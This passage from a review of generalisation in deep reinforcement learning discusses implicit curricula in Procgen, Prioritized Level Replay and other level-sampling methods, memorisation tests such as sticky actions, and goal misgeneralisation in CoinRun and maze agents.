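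Suppose an agent spends 10% of its steps in an easy context with a loss of 0.5 per step, 20% in a medium one with a loss of 1, and 70% in a hard one with a loss of 0.1. Its average loss is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.07 = 0.32, and the highest loss in any context is 1, so the efficiency is 32%. If it split its steps evenly among the three contexts, the efficiency would be 53%.

A value of 100% isn't necessarily a good target, because an agent could reach it by practising only one context, which might leave it unable to play the others. The measure also includes loss due to luck, which practice can't remove.

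Tan and colleagues plotted this efficiency for eight games against the improvement that Prioritized Level Replay brings over ordinary PPO. The improvement tended to be larger in games with low efficiency, which fits the idea that uniform sampling wastes practice in those games. But the plot has only eight points, and they call the correlation only a potential one.

### Taking contexts away

Removing some contexts is a better test of whether they help with the others. Tan and colleagues sorted each game's contexts into three groups by loss per sample, then trained new agents with one group missing and tested them on every context, including the missing ones. Settings 1, 2 and 3 appear to leave out the easy, medium and hard contexts respectively. The table lists the games that Tan and colleagues single out.

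| Setting | Learning stalled | Overall score improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heist | |
| 2 | CoinRun, Ninja | Heist |
| 3 | | Climber, CoinRun, Heist |

The games where learning stalled are good evidence that some contexts prepare the agent for others. The total number of steps stayed the same, so the agents had more practice on the contexts that remained. Learning therefore can't have stalled because the agents had less practice on the hard levels.

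In CoinRun and Ninja, the missing group was apparently the medium contexts. The theory of Huang and colleagues would predict this, since a gap in the range of difficulty can leave an agent with nothing it is ready to learn next. Heist fits the theory less well, because its agents seem to have needed the easy contexts but did better without the medium ones. That looks more like the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, where easy examples were enough to make the hard ones learnable.

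Leaving out the hard contexts improved the overall score in three games. Tan and colleagues suggest that the agent learned little from practising those contexts because they were too difficult, and that removing them freed steps for more useful practice. In many other cases, the agents did well on contexts they had never practised. Skills can therefore transfer between contexts, as a curriculum requires, but this also means that many contexts are dispensable.

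The size of these effects is hard to judge because they are shown as heat maps, where readers can see whether a score rose or fell but can't easily compare the change with the spread between runs. The results also differ a lot between games, and Tan and colleagues conclude that more contexts, or more varied ones, don't always help in a straightforward way.

### Adding contexts to Leaper

Tan and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in Leaper, where the agent has to cross lanes of traffic and then a river, using logs. In easy mode, each level has equal numbers of road and water lanes, from zero to three of each, which gives four contexts.

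With these four contexts, the loss came first from levels with no lanes and then from levels with one lane of each kind. It then shifted slowly to levels with two of each, but hadn't concentrated on levels with three of each by the end of the 25 million steps.

Tan and colleagues then added six contexts that connected the original four. The loss began to move towards the hardest of the original contexts after about 2 million steps. In another version, they allowed all 16 combinations of zero to three road lanes and zero to three water lanes. This also sped up learning, though less than adding six contexts did.

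The speed-up is striking because adding contexts left a smaller share of episodes for the hardest one, which has three road lanes and three water lanes. When all contexts are equally likely, the agent plays it in a quarter of its episodes with four contexts, a tenth with ten, and a sixteenth with 16.

The levels didn't have to be easier on average either. The average level has three lanes in total both in the original game and when all 16 combinations are equally likely, yet the agent with 16 contexts learned faster. The 16 contexts added smaller steps between levels, such as one more road lane without an extra water lane.

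More variety also doesn't explain why six new contexts worked better than twelve, since the larger set was more varied. With twelve, the agent got less practice on each context, and some of the additions, such as three road lanes and no river, may have been less useful preparation for the rest. These results are the most direct evidence that intermediate levels help a Procgen agent learn hard ones, although they come from a single game.

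### Contexts and training levels

None of these experiments varied the number of levels in a training set. Tan and colleagues always drew levels from the full range, so their agents had no fixed set to memorise and no train-test gap. They say they plan to explore whether the implicit curriculum depends on the number of contexts. The later studies described below don't address this question.

A larger training set also doesn't necessarily contain more contexts. A random set of 100 easy-mode Leaper levels contains about 25 from each of the four contexts, and a random set of 100,000 contains about 25,000 from each. The larger set has no more stepping stones of the kind that Tan and colleagues added, because the generator never makes a level with two road lanes and one water lane. Levels within a context still differ in the timing of cars and logs, and some of those differences may affect difficulty.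 But the Leaper result doesn't automatically apply to the sweeps, where researchers added levels without changing the generator.

### One hard level

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on a single hard level for 200 million steps in each of eight games (CoinRun, CaveFlyer, Leaper, Jumper, Maze, Heist, Climber and Ninja) and got an average return of zero. Six of these games are also among the nine that Tan and colleagues studied, and in all six, agents learned when they trained on the full range of levels.

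None of that practice helped, because it never led to a reward. If every attempt earns zero, no action turns out better than expected, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. The only other term that affects the policy is the entropy bonus, which encourages varied behaviour but doesn't direct it towards the goal.

Cobbe and colleagues compare these levels to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with rare rewards. They didn't test whether an agent trained on a large set can solve these levels, and the experiment doesn't show whether the agent needs an easier level or just more levels.

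The Heist result from C-Procgen helps to separate these. Agents that apparently lacked only the easy contexts also stalled, even though they had an endless supply of different levels. In that game at least, having many levels did not make up for the lack of easy ones.

Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, start from a single hard environment and generate easier versions of it. In their example, a fire engine has to cross a 16-tile forest without driving onto a burning tile. Their program changes tiles, for instance by replacing a burning one with a road, and orders the resulting versions from easiest to hardest. Liu and David report families in which no single environment was enough for training, but the environments worked together. This is an explicit curriculum, so it shows that easier versions can help when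 a designer puts them in order.

### How Prioritized Level Replay picks a level

An explicit curriculum can also test how good the implicit one is. If uniform sampling already gives the agent useful levels at the right time, changing how often each level comes up should not help much.

*Prioritized Level Replay*, by Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel, describes the best-known method of this kind. The method requires only the ability to return to a level by its seed. At the start of each episode, it either picks a level the agent hasn't played yet or replays an old one. The chance of a replay equals the share of training levels already played, so once the agent has played all of them, every episode is a replay.

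After each episode, the level gets a new score, which is the average absolute difference, over all the steps, between the critic's prediction and the better estimate that PPO calculates using what happened next. A high score means that the critic's predictions were far too high or far too low.

The method chooses a level to replay with probability

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P<sub>score</sub> + ρ × P<sub>stale</sub>

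To get P<sub>score</sub>, it ranks the levels from highest score to lowest and makes each level's probability proportional to (1/rank)<sup>1/β</sup>. P<sub>stale</sub> is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. P<sub>stale</sub> is needed because a level's score goes out of date as the agent improves, and only playing the level again can correct it.

On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues set both β and ρ to 0.1. With β at 0.1, the formula raises 1/rank to the tenth power, so the second-ranked level is 1,024 times less likely than the first. The top-ranked level gets about 90% of all replays until its score drops. Staleness determines the other 10%, which brings each of 200 levels back about once in 2,000 episodes on average, compared with about once in 200 under uniform sampling.

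Jiang and colleagues expected this to produce a curriculum because levels at the limit of the agent's ability should get high scores, and the high scores should move to harder levels as the agent improves. Tan and colleagues later gave the same reason for their loss patterns.

They checked this in MiniGrid, where they could sort levels by difficulty, for instance by the number of rooms. The sampling probability did shift towards harder levels during training. In one of the harder tasks, a useful order appeared only after about 4,000 updates. The plots show one randomly chosen run per task, so they don't show how reliable the shift is.

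### Gains over uniform sampling

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with uniform sampling on all 16 Procgen games, using 200 levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. Test return improved significantly in ten games. It was 28% higher on average and 35% higher in hard mode.

The gains varied widely between games. In BigFish, where the agent grows by eating smaller fish, test return nearly tripled, from 3.7 to 10.9. The average gain in the other 15 games was about 17%. In Maze, test return was 5.5 with either method. Combining the method with UCB-DrAC, which alters the images the agent sees so that it relies less on their exact appearance, raised the average gain across all 16 games to 76%.

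*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, one of the recent papers that use the method, describes it as widely adopted.

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with five runs per game and found almost the same average gain, 30%. It also reports the training scores, which show where the gain comes from. In the table, "prioritised" means sampling by value error, as in Prioritized Level Replay. The last row is the average across games after scaling each game's scores so that the uniform agents' test score is 100.

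| Game | Uniform, training | Uniform, unseen | Prioritised, training | Prioritised, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 10.5 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| Leaper | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Plunder | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| StarPilot | 31.8 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Miner | 12.6 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| All 16 games | 153.1 | 100.0 | 170.4 | 130.3 |

Across all the games, the test score rises by 30.3 points, of which 17.3 come from a higher training score and 13.0 from a narrower train-test gap. So reordering the same 200 levels can both raise the training score and narrow the gap, as adding levels does in the sweeps.

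The split varies by game. Leaper had no gap to begin with, and the whole gain came from the training score. Reaching the far side earns 10 points, so the uniform agents crossed about 44% of their levels and the prioritised agents about 72%. This fits the C-Procgen recordings, in which uniform sampling left agents stuck before the hardest Leaper contexts. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the training score fell by 4.2 points and the gap shrank by slightly more, so the test score barely changed.

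### Less memorisation or a better order

Garcin and colleagues argue that prioritised sampling also makes memorisation harder, so a higher score under this method may not come from a better ordering of levels. Recognising a level helps the critic predict its reward. A level with a very small prediction error is therefore probably one the network has begun to recognise, and prioritised sampling avoids such levels.

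They tested this by training a simple classifier to guess which of the 200 levels an agent was playing from the features that its actor and critic shared. The classifier was right 49% of the time for uniform agents and 35% for prioritised ones, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across games and sampling methods, agents whose features carried more information about the level tended to have larger train-test gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

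They also tried choosing levels directly by how hard they were to identify. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 19% and cut the average gap from 53.1 points to 16.1, but it didn't make the agents better at the game. Their training score fell to 113.1 and their test score to 97.0, slightly below the test score under uniform sampling.

In an earlier version of the study, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) conclude that generalisation improves mainly because of stronger regularisation, meaning less fitting to individual levels, rather than faster learning. They argue this because test scores improved more than training scores. The later figures show the same pattern, but a rise in the training score matches more than half of the test gain. Less memorisation could also raise the training score,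 so this doesn't refute their conclusion, but the narrower gap can't account for all of the improvement.

Leaper is the clearest exception. Prioritised sampling raised both of its scores by more than half, yet the classifier identified levels about equally well, at 10% for prioritised agents and 12% for uniform ones. A separate estimate of the information in the features was higher for the prioritised agents. Better-timed practice on the harder contexts is therefore a more likely explanation for Leaper's higher scores than less memorisation.

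Garcin and colleagues also mixed prioritised sampling with some uniform sampling. The average training score stayed about the same, at 171.4, while the gap grew from 40.1 to 46.0. They take this as a sign that faster learning and better generalisation come from different mechanisms. The test scores, 130.3 and 125.4, are close relative to the spread between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

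### Prediction error as a guide to difficulty

The argument for Prioritized Level Replay assumes that the critic makes its largest errors on levels of the right difficulty. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption for two later scoring rules. Both try to estimate regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's current return. One averages the critic's errors but counts only those where the outcome was better than predicted. The other compares the critic's predictions with the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

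Rutherford and colleagues used JaxNav, a simulated robot that has to reach a goal using distance readings from a laser sensor. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1 and compared each level's score with its learnability, which they define as

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

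The rule based on the highest return showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. The other rule showed a weak correlation with learnability, but the correlation was so noisy that solved levels often got high scores. As a result, agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that this happens because the critic can't estimate value accurately when the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings.

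With several robots at once, the existing methods did no better than training on random levels. These included Prioritized Level Replay and its extension ACCEL, which makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the Procgen results. The Procgen studies scored levels by the size of all the critic's errors, while the JaxNav study used the two regret rules. The JaxNav agents also trained on a constant supply of generated levels, so memorising a small set was much less of a problem. If part of the Procgen gain comes from reducing memorisation, that part should disappear when new levels are always available.

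Rutherford and colleagues then built Sampling For Learnability, which measures success rates directly. It regularly tries the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. By default, half of the training levels come from this collection and half are random. The method did better than random levels, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL in single-robot JaxNav, multi-robot JaxNav and two grid-world domains. In one of the tests, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the ones it found hardest.

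The choice of p × (1 − p) is related to the implicit curriculum. If one network weight sets the success rate through a logistic curve, p × (1 − p) is how fast the success rate changes with that weight. Levels that the agent solves about half the time therefore already have the strongest influence on such a weight under uniform sampling. Sampling For Learnability increases their influence by having the agent play them more often.

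However, this success doesn't show that a better order of levels reduces the experience an agent needs. With the default settings, each search for suitable levels runs 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps. Two and a half searches would use up the 25-million-step budget of Procgen's easy mode. The method is practical because the simulators run very fast on graphics processors. In several comparisons, Rutherford and colleagues matched computing time or the number of policy updates instead of steps. On a fixed step budget, as in the sweeps, the result could be different.

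### Recent work

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied Prioritized Level Replay to levels produced by a world model instead of a game generator. The world model, a network that predicts the next image from past images and actions, was trained on recordings of seven Procgen games. Agents trained entirely on its predictions. They spent half of the training rounds replaying starting points where rewards had been higher than the critic's estimate, and the other half trying random starting points and episode lengths.

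Güzel and colleagues report that their agents perform much better on new levels than leading methods that learn from recordings. They also argue that the replay rule leads to a curriculum of rising difficulty. But their agents differ from those methods in having both a world model and a replay rule, so the comparison can't show how much the order of practice contributes.

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) attributes some cases of stalled learning to poor estimates of how a change to the policy would affect its return, a cause unrelated to the order of levels. PPO makes these estimates from a batch of experience collected from several copies of the environment, and it updates the network repeatedly on that batch. In some conditions, the estimates become too poor to guide further improvement, and the agent's score stops rising even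 though exploration and network size aren't the problem.

The remedy is to make smaller updates or collect more experience between them. Adding parallel copies of the environment does both. With more than a million copies, agents kept improving for up to a trillion steps in a complex open-ended environment.

In the hard-mode Procgen experiments, agents collected experience from 256 copies of the environment at a time. An agent that levelled off at a low training score with a small training set might have lacked intermediate levels, or its updates might have been too noisy. The original sweep didn't vary the number of copies, so its results can't separate these two explanations. But noisy updates could explain why training return rises with the number of levels only if they were a bigger problem with few levels than with many, and it isn't obvious why they would be.

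### Reordering levels and adding levels

Prioritized Level Replay keeps the same 200 levels and changes how often the agent plays each one, while a larger training set adds levels but leaves the average mix of difficulty unchanged. When reordering raises the training score, it shows that uniform sampling was not making the best use of the practice, but not that extra levels would help by improving the order.

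A large gain from prioritised sampling can be evidence against an implicit curriculum under uniform sampling. In Leaper, agents improved greatly under prioritised sampling because uniform sampling had left them unable to cross most of their levels, so any implicit curriculum in that game was a poor one. A small gain is ambiguous, because uniform sampling may already be close to the best order, or the scoring rule may prioritise the wrong levels.

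A better test would combine the two changes by training agents on sets of several sizes, with uniform and prioritised sampling for each size, and measuring every agent's training return with all its levels weighted equally. If large sets help mainly because they produce a better order of levels, prioritised sampling should give a small set most of the same benefit, and its advantage over uniform sampling should shrink as levels are added. If they help mainly by preventing memorisation, agents trained on small sets should remain behind unless the sampling method also stops them from recognising levels.

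Garcin and colleagues ran an experiment of this form in Miner, a game about digging for diamonds. With uniform sampling, more levels narrowed the gap and raised the test score, as in the earlier sweeps. With prioritised sampling, the test score didn't improve, and the gap narrowed only because the training score fell.

The agents trained with prioritised sampling still learned, scoring about as well on their mix of levels as the uniform agents did on theirs. But their mix differed from the one in the test, so practice on it was less useful. Garcin and colleagues measure this effect as the agent's average score on the levels as it samples them, minus its average score with all training levels weighted equally. In Miner, this difference closely matched the training points lost by switching from uniform to prioritised sampling. An explicit curriculum can therefore fail even if it improves the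 order of levels, because it also changes which levels the agent practises most.

New levels can have the same problem if they come from a different generator. Garcin and colleagues gave agents 512 grid-world levels in which green moss tended to lie near a hidden goal and lava further away. Some methods added levels without preserving this pattern. Agents trained with those methods had small train-test gaps but scored badly on both the original training levels and the test levels, because they had learned to solve a different kind of maze. Garcin and colleagues did better by training a generative model on the 512 levels and using it to produce similar ones. Agents trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on unseen levels.

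In MiniGrid, by contrast, a better order made up for a much smaller training set. Agents trained with Prioritized Level Replay on about 6,000 levels of a maze task achieved higher test returns than agents that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels. When Jiang and colleagues adapted their method to use the full range of levels, it again did better than uniform sampling, which did not produce the best learning order even with an almost unlimited supply of levels.

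## When a large gap exposes a flaw and when a small one hides it

In the experiments so far, every training episode used a level drawn at random or picked by an algorithm. In the Atari games that served as the field's main benchmark, however, the player always starts from the same state and meets the same challenges in the same order. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this arrangement in Procgen, and agents trained this way looked competent until they played other levels.

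### Levels in a fixed sequence

In this experiment, every episode began on the same level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, always in the same order, and the episode ended when the agent failed. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. The team used easy mode and trained four agents per game.

In most games, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became good at the first several, which gave what Cobbe and colleagues call "an illusion of meaningful progress". When tested under the same rules but with levels in a random sequence, the agents did so badly that they must have learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as a "crucial hidden flaw" in training on a fixed sequence. The flaw is hidden because the training curve looks like ordinary learning, and in Atari researchers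 usually have only that curve.

The size of this gap can't be compared with the gaps in the sweeps, because one episode here can cover many levels. An agent that passes each level with probability q completes q/(1 − q) levels per episode on average. That is nine levels at a pass rate of 90% and one at 50%, so a moderate difference in skill becomes a ninefold difference in return. The low test scores are the more important result.

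### Few levels or a fixed order

Unlike in ordinary Procgen training, the agent in the fixed sequence meets only about 20 distinct levels, always in the same order. The test changed both the number of levels and their ordering at once, so it can't show which change hurt performance.

The agent effectively trains on fewer than 20 levels, because most of its practice comes from the start of the sequence. If it passes each level 80% of the time, it reaches the tenth in 13% of episodes and the twentieth in 1.4%.

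A fixed order could also do harm. Under random sampling, an agent that can't solve a hard level still practises on easier ones. But if it has to master the levels in a fixed, arbitrary order, an agent stuck on the third level never sees the fourth, even if the fourth is easy and would teach it what it needs. An implicit curriculum can't form under those conditions.

Two further experiments would separate the effects. One would train agents on the same 20 levels in random order, and the other would shuffle the training levels at test time to see whether the agents need the familiar order. Cobbe and colleagues report neither, but other work shows that a small number of levels is enough to cause this kind of failure. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of randomly sampled grid mazes. The agent had to collect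 objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones, and the highest possible reward was 2.1. The table shows the average of the three best agents on the simplest type of maze.

| Training mazes | Reward on training mazes | Reward on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With ten mazes, the agents play perfectly in training but score zero on new mazes, even though they never saw the training mazes in a fixed order. The training score is at its maximum in every row, so it does not reveal the difference.

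A large gap can also come partly from the network. The agents in the table had convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, so what they learn about an object in one corner also works in another. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with plain networks without this property. These agents again had a training reward of 2.1 throughout, but after training on 1,000 mazes they scored 1.6 on new ones, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional agents.

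### Training on a single level

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on as few as one level of a simple version of *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to grab a key and leave through a door without getting killed. The game comes with five human-designed levels, and the team wrote a generator to make more. They trained the agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm related to PPO, and compared them with an agent that chose actions at random.

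The table shows scores after 60 million steps, averaged over four agents per row. Bold scores are on levels from the agent's own training set. The last column shows scores on a set of 30 generated levels at the highest difficulty. The maximum score is 10 on level 3, 8 on the other designed levels and 6.87 on the generated set.

| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Generated |
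|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 | **6.97** | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | **5.93** | 0.07 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | **6.95** | **7.17** | **7.20** | **8.17** | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated levels | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |

Agents trained on one level do worse than random play in six of the ten comparisons on other levels. Some of the differences are small and the table gives no spread between runs, so it is safer to conclude that these agents are about as good as random play. Level difficulty doesn't explain the low scores, because on level 4, agents trained on level 0 score −0.58 while agents trained on level 4 score 5.93. The pattern is much the same on level 0, where the agents trained on level 4 are the ones that score low.

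Justesen and colleagues don't explain how training can make an agent worse than random. Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in their guessing task, where an agent that had never needed a second guess kept repeating the same wrong answer. A Zelda agent that keeps walking into a wall would also do worse than one that wanders.

Agents trained on four levels scored 6.95 on level 0, almost the same as the 6.97 scored by agents trained on one. On level 4, which was new to both groups, the score rose from −0.58 with one training level to 1.91 with four. That is a large improvement for three extra levels, though 1.91 is still only about a quarter of the maximum.

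### Random starts and sticky actions

Atari researchers had tried several ways to discourage memorisation without building new levels. One was to start each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so that the agent takes over at a slightly different moment. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that 30 starting states make memorisation harder but still possible. Another method was to start each episode from a random point in a recording of human play. In both cases, the game is as predictable as before once the agent takes over.

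*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed sticky actions instead. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The average delay is a third of a step, so a player who watches the screen can easily correct for it, but a memorised script soon goes wrong. If each action in the script differs from the one before, the chance that 20 in a row go through on time is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%.

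To check this, Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute, which exploits the fact that the game never varies. It stores every sequence of play it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally tries a random change. The method is crude, but in an earlier comparison it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues ran both the Brute and DQN, the standard algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues also used, for 50 million frames in five games, with and without sticky actions.

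| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute loses at least 60% of its score in every game. DQN loses 11% in Asterix, and its scores in the other four games change by less than 3%. Sticky actions are therefore a good test for scripts. DQN might still have memorised what to do on each familiar screen instead of learning to play in general, since the repeated actions would hardly affect the score of an agent like that.

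Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues showed that this can happen. They needed agents that had certainly memorised their training mazes, so they randomised the rewards, as in the Cartpole test described earlier. Each object in a maze was equally likely to be good or bad, and its value stayed fixed for that maze. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes earned 2.0 out of 2.1 on them, and −0.1 on new mazes with normal rewards.

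Training with random starts, which place the agent at a random spot in the maze, raised test scores a little, but the agents could still memorise random rewards almost perfectly. Training with sticky actions at 25% gave much the same result, as did combining the two.

Both methods also failed as tests for memorisation. When the team trained agents without them and added them only to evaluate the agents on the training mazes, the overfitted agents still scored high. Under sticky actions, agents trained on 10 mazes scored almost as well as agents trained on 10,000, although the first group failed on new mazes and the second played them perfectly.

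In a maze, for example, an agent that repeats an action unintentionally ends up a square or so away from where it meant to be. It has probably stood on that square during training too, and learned which way to go from there. Because it has memorised the whole maze, being slightly off course doesn't matter. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels even for games that already contain randomness.

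### When both scores are poor

Small gaps can be just as misleading. Cobbe and colleagues note that in some Procgen games, the gap after training on 500 levels is fairly small only because the agents do badly on both the training and test levels.

The clearest example is Frogs, another game in the study by Justesen and colleagues, in which a frog has to cross roads and rivers. Agents that trained on a constant supply of hard levels made no progress in 40 million steps. They won no test levels at that difficulty, the same as random play, so the train-test gap was about zero.

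The team then tried an explicit curriculum. The generator's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. Agents trained this way for the same number of steps won 57% of the hard test levels. Both methods used a new level for every episode, so there was no overfitting to reduce, and a researcher who looked only at the train-test gap would have expected little from the change.

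The same method failed in Boulderdash, a game about digging for gems, even though the agents scored well in training. They stopped winning when the difficulty reached 0.2, so they trained only on easy levels. On hard levels, they scored 4.86, compared with 8.32 for agents that had trained on hard levels throughout. When an algorithm controls the difficulty, a high training score may only mean that the levels are easy.

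Comparing scores with random play, as Keshari recommends, reveals most cases of this kind. Cobbe and colleagues use a different baseline. They trained a policy that could not see the screen and treated its score as what an agent can get trivially. In easy mode, this blind policy earns about 5 out of 10 in CoinRun and Maze, and 3.5 in Heist. In the earlier Maze result, agents scored 5.5 on new levels with either uniform sampling or Prioritized Level Replay. That is only half a point more than the blind policy, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of choosing levels is better for learning to solve mazes.

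### When every level shares a pattern

Training and test scores can also both be high even though the agent has learned the wrong behaviour. This happens when the training and test levels share a pattern that makes another behaviour as successful as the intended one. In CoinRun, for example, running right works as well as looking for the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which of the two the agents had learned. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then placed the coin at a random reachable spot. With that many levels, the ordinary train-test gap in CoinRun is close to zero.

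When the coin was moved, the agents still dodged the obstacles and jumped the pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

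The score alone can't distinguish these failures, and it can make the agent look better than it is. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character crossing the level often bumps into the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. When the paper's agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

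Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

They also propose a formal way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely incompetent. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the test level:

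p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p(τ | R) × η(R)

p<sub>device</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p(τ | d) × η(d)

An agent with a low return has the wrong goal if its path is more probable, on average, if it is pursuing some reward function R than if it is following some fixed rule d with no goal behind it. The first probability is averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η(R).

In a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the old goal position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered until it happened to cross a memorised route. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games they watched where the agents went instead.

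### Why more levels of the same kind don't help

Adding levels from the same generator can't fix this failure. The generator always puts the coin at the right, so running right works whether the agent trains on a hundred levels or a hundred thousand.

Training on more levels may even make the failure possible. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal only if its training was diverse enough to teach it skills that still work in a new environment. An agent trained on 100 levels, whose critic seems partly to track the number of time steps left, often dies on a new level long before the end, while one trained on 100,000 levels can run past the coin on almost any level. Closing the train-test gap replaces the first kind of failure with the second, which the gap doesn't reveal.

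The actor and the critic can learn different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from various points in the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin usually is. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic expected a reward at the wall.

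Sometimes a test has no single right answer. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the result counts as a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

A change in proportions can be enough to reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key each time. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is a good plan. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

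### Varying the position of the coin

The remedy is to break the pattern during training. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages helped more.

This result is surprising because those levels barely affect the training score. Suppose an agent that runs right misses the coin in 41% of the levels where the coin has moved, as in the 2023 experiment. If only 2% of training levels have a moved coin, the agent loses 0.8% of its possible return. A researcher would hardly notice the loss, but training can still correct the behaviour, probably because the agent loses no reward on the other 98% of levels by going to the coin instead.

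Agents can learn to pursue the coin without seeing it everywhere in the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect coins placed elsewhere.

Agents needed more varied training levels in mazes than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and these agents went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger region around the corner. Test scores improved, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner is still a good start when the cheese is always nearby. In the CoinRun experiment with 2% of levels changed, the coin could be anywhere, so the shortcut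 failed completely in some levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) connects this problem to the choice of training levels. It calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different results. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is one example. An agent that takes the shortcut has high regret on such a level, because it could have earned much more reward. A method that favours levels with high regret should therefore pick distinguishing levels more often than uniform sampling would, giving the agent more practice where the shortcut fails.

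Regret-based training usually worked in the experiments. When 1% of the mazes in a version of the corner task were distinguishing, agents trained with uniform sampling still went for the corner, while agents trained with each of the regret-based methods went for the cheese. Some of the methods worked with even fewer distinguishing levels. The exception was in Keys and Chests, where one way of estimating regret did not favour distinguishing levels. The methods also need at least a few distinguishing levels. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, no ordering of the mazes can teach the agent to look elsewhere.

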